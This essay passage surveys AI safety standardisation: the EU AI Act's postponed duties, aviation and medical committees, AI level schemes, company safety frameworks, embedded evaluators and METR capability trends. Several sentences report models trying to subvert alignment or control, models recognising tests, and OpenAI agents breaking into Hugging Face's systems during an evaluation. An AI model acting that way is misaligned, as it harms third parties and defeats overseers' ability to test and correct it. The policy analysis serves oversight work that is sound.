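The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the committee's standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among its reasons, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

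The EU set the date its law would apply before the standards were finished, so a late committee could in practice delay the law. None of the older cases went quite like this. The FAA, for example, adopted DO-178 after RTCA had finished it, so a slow committee would have held up guidance but not a statute. Nobody has shown that committee members deliberately slowed the work, but a company that gains 16 months without new duties has little reason to hurry its engineers.

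Drafts in progress are confidential, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so outsiders have trouble judging how far the work has come. Trade unionists have to go through their national standards body for details. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about the committee's transparency and range of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

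### What the engineering societies have written

IEEE's 7000 series covers the ethics and safety of autonomous systems. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how engineers can identify the values of people affected by a system and turn those values into requirements. ISO and the IEC adopted the standard in 2022.

IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design, took from 2017 to 2024 to complete. A fail-safe system moves to a safe state when something goes wrong, much as a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition. The working group collected a long list of older sources, including DO-178C, all seven parts of IEC 61508 and the official reports on the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. But there is little public sign that a regulator or large buyer was waiting for the standard. IEEE 1228, the neglected standard on software safety plans, also lacked that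 demand.

SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked together on machine learning in aircraft since 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. EUROCAE lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. The groups began by examining why existing standards were inadequate for machine learning. DO-178 calls for developers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. A machine-learning program's behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, and engineers cannot tell which requirement a given number serves.

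The committee set out this problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page information report that compares machine learning with the older standards. The committee considered this gap analysis necessary before it could offer regulators a means of compliance. Its next document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a 25-page taxonomy "not intended to provide guidance, objectives, or safety considerations". It is also an information report, as J3016 was at first.

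Developers need the guidance in ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish it in June 2026, seven years after the committee began. The taxonomy concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for both a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and supporting information on ED-324.

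AAMI took a shorter route by building on ISO 14971, the international standard that medical device makers already use to manage risk. It published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning in 2022, and a revised version followed in 2023. The guidance adds hazards that a maker of conventional devices might overlook. For example, a model trained on one hospital's patients may do worse at another, and clinicians may come to trust its output too much. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in devices refers manufacturers to AAMI's document. The document probably found a user so quickly because it extended a process that regulators already relied on.

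### Countries, companies and officials

Four other bodies have published documents that companies use, though mostly by choice.

| Body | What it is | Main output | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, with national members | Definitions (2022), risk guidance (2023) and ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard (2023) | Companies that want a certificate to show customers |
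| Frontier Model Forum | Association of leading AI developers, founded in 2023 | Reports on testing and on company safety frameworks | Chiefly its members |
| MLCommons | Consortium of companies and academics | AILuminate (2024), a benchmark that grades chatbots on harmful answers | Developers comparing models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government office, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | Tests of models, often under voluntary agreements | Government agencies and the companies tested |

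CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, named that framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a reasonable risk programme. Voluntary documents have often gained force this way, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a guide for German companies, covers ISO/IEC 42001 together with its European counterpart to show what evidence now counts under the Act. European firms may therefore end up with two similar management systems.

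The Frontier Model Forum is in a similar position to the carmakers' association whose guidelines displaced SAE's 15-second rule. Its members would have to follow any standard on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and they also write the documents closest to one. The Forum could compete with professional societies by controlling its own standard, or it could give a society's committee an unusually well-informed first draft.

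### Workshops and a new association

Some of the informal meetings grew directly out of the older ones. SAFECOMP, the EWICS conference, has hosted a workshop on AI safety engineering since 2018. Two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, added safety workshops in 2019. These workshops usually produce a volume of papers, which committee members can read but regulators cannot cite as rules.

Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club set up a working group that publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. In 2021 researchers at York, where the Goal Structuring Notation came from, published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Like the EWICS guidelines, these texts give a later committee a starting point.

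The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the closest thing the field has to its own professional society. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government AI summit there, and called on governments to act. The association has no technical standard, but this is little evidence about its prospects, since the Human Factors Society existed for decades before it published one.

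### Levels for AI systems

Several groups have tried to give AI the sort of numbered scale that J3016 gave cars.

| Scheme | What a higher level means |
|---|---|
| EASA's AI levels, 1 to 3 | The AI takes over more of the work and authority from people |
| IEEE 7001 (2021), levels 0 to 5 | A particular group, such as users or accident investigators, can find out more about why the system acted as it did |
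| *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind | The model performs better compared with skilled people |
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (2023) | The model could do more damage, so it needs stronger safeguards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), classes I to III | Existing functional safety methods cover less of the technology |
| AI Assurance Levels (2026), 1 to 4 | An outside audit justifies more confidence |

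The three driving scales of 2013 described nearly the same thing, so SAE could absorb BASt's categories and NHTSA could drop its own. These six scales describe different things, so they cannot merge that way. For example, an aircraft system at EASA's level 1 might contain class III technology, because the level describes the pilot's role and the class describes the engineers' methods.

The Google DeepMind researchers hoped their scale would be useful in the same way as the J3016 driving levels. Their scale rates performance separately from autonomy, which avoids the complaint that J3016 uses one number to describe both the machine and the human.

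SC 42 and experts from the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 wrote TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods that people can identify. For class III, nobody has an adequate set of methods. A plant owner can learn from the class whether anyone knows how to demonstrate that a function is dependable, but not how dependable it must be, which a safety integrity level specifies.

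Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its original AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. As with safety integrity levels, reaching a level triggers requirements. But Anthropic, which has to meet those requirements, also wrote the scale and decides when a model has reached a level. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) partly to address that problem. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor.

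### Safety frameworks and resident evaluators

For frontier models, companies' own safety frameworks have so far mattered more than committee documents. A safety framework states which model abilities the company would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add. Anthropic and OpenAI both published one in 2023. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, follow it, and explain how they have incorporated national and international standards. The law makes companies' frameworks enforceable before most of the relevant standards exist.

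The EU did something similar for general-purpose models. Instead of requesting harmonised standards, the Commission points to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. According to the European Parliament briefing, however, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, working through comments from about a thousand participants. Because they did not need a ballot of national bodies, they could act somewhat like the neutral person with power to break deadlocks whom Farrell and Simcoe recommend.

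The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires a developer to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must also describe these assignments in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The study traces these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

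#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

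The limits showed within weeks, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders must trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

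OpenAI's pilot followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions it works under. Transluce has a narrower assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

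OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) gave a harsher verdict a month before METR's team started. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

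Many boiler inspectors in the 1910s worked for insurers, and owners could not easily ignore a bad report. METR has no such leverage over AI companies. The inspectors also worked from the ASME code, which was written by a body that did not own the boilers, while a METR evaluator inside Anthropic works from Anthropic's framework and METR's own methods. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

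### The argument over standards for frontier AI

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for AI standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He argued that international standards could spread good safety practice between countries and help competing companies and countries trust each other. If others can check that a developer follows a common process, its rivals have less reason to cut corners. He also noted that SC 42 and IEEE were mainly working on market efficiency and ethics rather than the dangers of very capable systems, and urged AI researchers to join their committees.

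Seven years later, his complaint about subject matter still largely holds. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how a company organises itself, and the standards requested under the AI Act cover systems with particular uses. The frameworks and the Code address the most capable models, but no consensus committee wrote them.

That gap is part of the current case for standards. If every company defines its own thresholds, nobody can compare two companies' safety claims, and a company can revise a threshold as its models approach it. Auditors also need agreed criteria, or each will decide privately what counts as good enough. The Commission's study supports the view that general duties, such as separating the people who take risks from those who check them, carry over from other industries.

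Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a difficulty for standards that rely on testing a finished product. It points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and rules. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this problem because it arose so much earlier in development.

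This objection is strong against a performance standard for released models but much weaker against a process standard, which can cover training and internal use. IEC 61508 similarly covers a system from the concept stage onward.

People also disagree about the legitimacy of harmonised standards. In practice, these standards determine what the AI Act requires of companies, and some of those requirements concern fundamental rights, on which engineers have no special authority. Defenders can answer that elected legislators chose to rely on standards and that the Commission checks the text, although that check comes at the end, when rejecting the text would cause another delay.

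Critics can cite the European delay as a case of standards holding back a law that was ready. Supporters can reply that the law was not ready, because companies would have faced duties with no agreed way to meet them. The regulation's recital is closer to the second view, since it cites late standards and late national arrangements as causes of a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

### Twenty months at the present pace

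METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group expresses what a model can do as a time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people.

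In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. RTCA's first committee took 20 months to write DO-178. At METR's rate, that period contains

20 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.6 doublings, and 2^(20 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 47.

A committee that began work when models could do 27-hour tasks, the longest in METR's November results, would finish when they could do tasks of about 1,270 hours, or 32 working weeks. This is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the pace will last. The result also depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. The last column uses METR's (2026) earlier estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

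| Time a group took | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178, first edition | 20 | 47-fold | 7-fold |
| HE74, human factors process | About 36 | About 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| EN 18286, from request to legal effect | 41 | About 2,700-fold | 58-fold |

Recent results provide a rough check. The leading model's horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025, doubling every 4.2 months on average, although METR changed its tasks during that time.

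#### Why the number is less solid than it looks

METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites one model whose horizon on that set was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and harder tasks, but still wrote in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

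Tasks that a computer can mark are also only part of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

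Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any single measure of AI ability, arguing that none has units that always stand for the same improvement, as degrees do for temperature. If so, a 47-fold rise in task length does not mean that a model is 47 times more capable or more dangerous. Even so, Naam's comparison concerns the size of the horizon more than its growth, and a committee would have trouble even at a fraction of METR's pace. At the slower seven-month rate, models would be attempting tasks seven times as long by the time a committee as quick as RTCA's had finished.

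Aircraft software changed far more slowly in 1980 than AI does now. The committee's guidance on planning, testing and independent checks still applied when DO-178 came out, and much of it applies today.

#### General-purpose systems and few developers

DO-178 and the FDA's human factors process both assume that the maker knows what the product will be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, because customers decide whether the model writes poems, runs a warehouse or looks for flaws in bank software. The model also has no equivalent of an operational design domain unless the developer imposes one.

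A company that builds a product on the model can do this analysis for that product. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply at that level, so they fit the older method better than rules on the models themselves do. This may also be why the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems first.

Only a few companies train frontier models, while consensus procedures suit an industry with many producers, users and independent specialists. AI developers employ many of the people who understand the technology, and they control access to it for most of the others. METR, for example, has used access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon in its research, and also assists the EU's AI Office. But a regulator with five or ten companies to watch can deal with each of them directly, which the FAA could not do with every avionics supplier. Resident evaluators are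 therefore more practical than they would be for boilers, and a standard is less necessary as a way to reach companies the regulator has no direct contact with.

### Definitions and process before measurement

If the working groups had waited for good measurement, most of the older documents would not exist. RTCA and AAMI both described a process because they could not measure the result directly. SAE defined Level 5 when no car was close to reaching it, and has been able to keep the definition as cars improved.

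The same texts suggest that definitions and duties survive fast change better than detailed specifications. The workstation standard went out of date because it specified particular equipment, and J2364 rested on an exact limit that its supporters struggled to justify. Assigning one person to own a risk and another to check their work makes as much sense for a model that can do month-long tasks as for one that can do hour-long tasks. The aviation committee's sequence of gap analysis, taxonomy and then guidance follows this logic, as does the EU's decision to begin with quality management.

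There are two good objections to a process standard for frontier AI. The first is that process standards record methods engineers already trust, and developers of frontier models are still inventing theirs. EUROCAE had a document on software practice ready in 1980, while TR 5469 had to include a class for technology that nobody knows how to assure. A committee might therefore approve methods that stop working, such as tests that newer models can recognise. The second is that companies can follow a process faithfully without becoming much safer, and the evidence that older process standards reduced accidents is thin. Both objections are weaker for definitions, which commit nobody to a method.

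A shared definition could help resolve a dispute about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says a model's maker meets the threshold when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, read the policy and METR's redacted report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Better data would narrow the disagreement, but someone also has to decide which earlier years supply the baseline and how many months make a rate "sustained". A working group could settle both questions without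 a new measurement.
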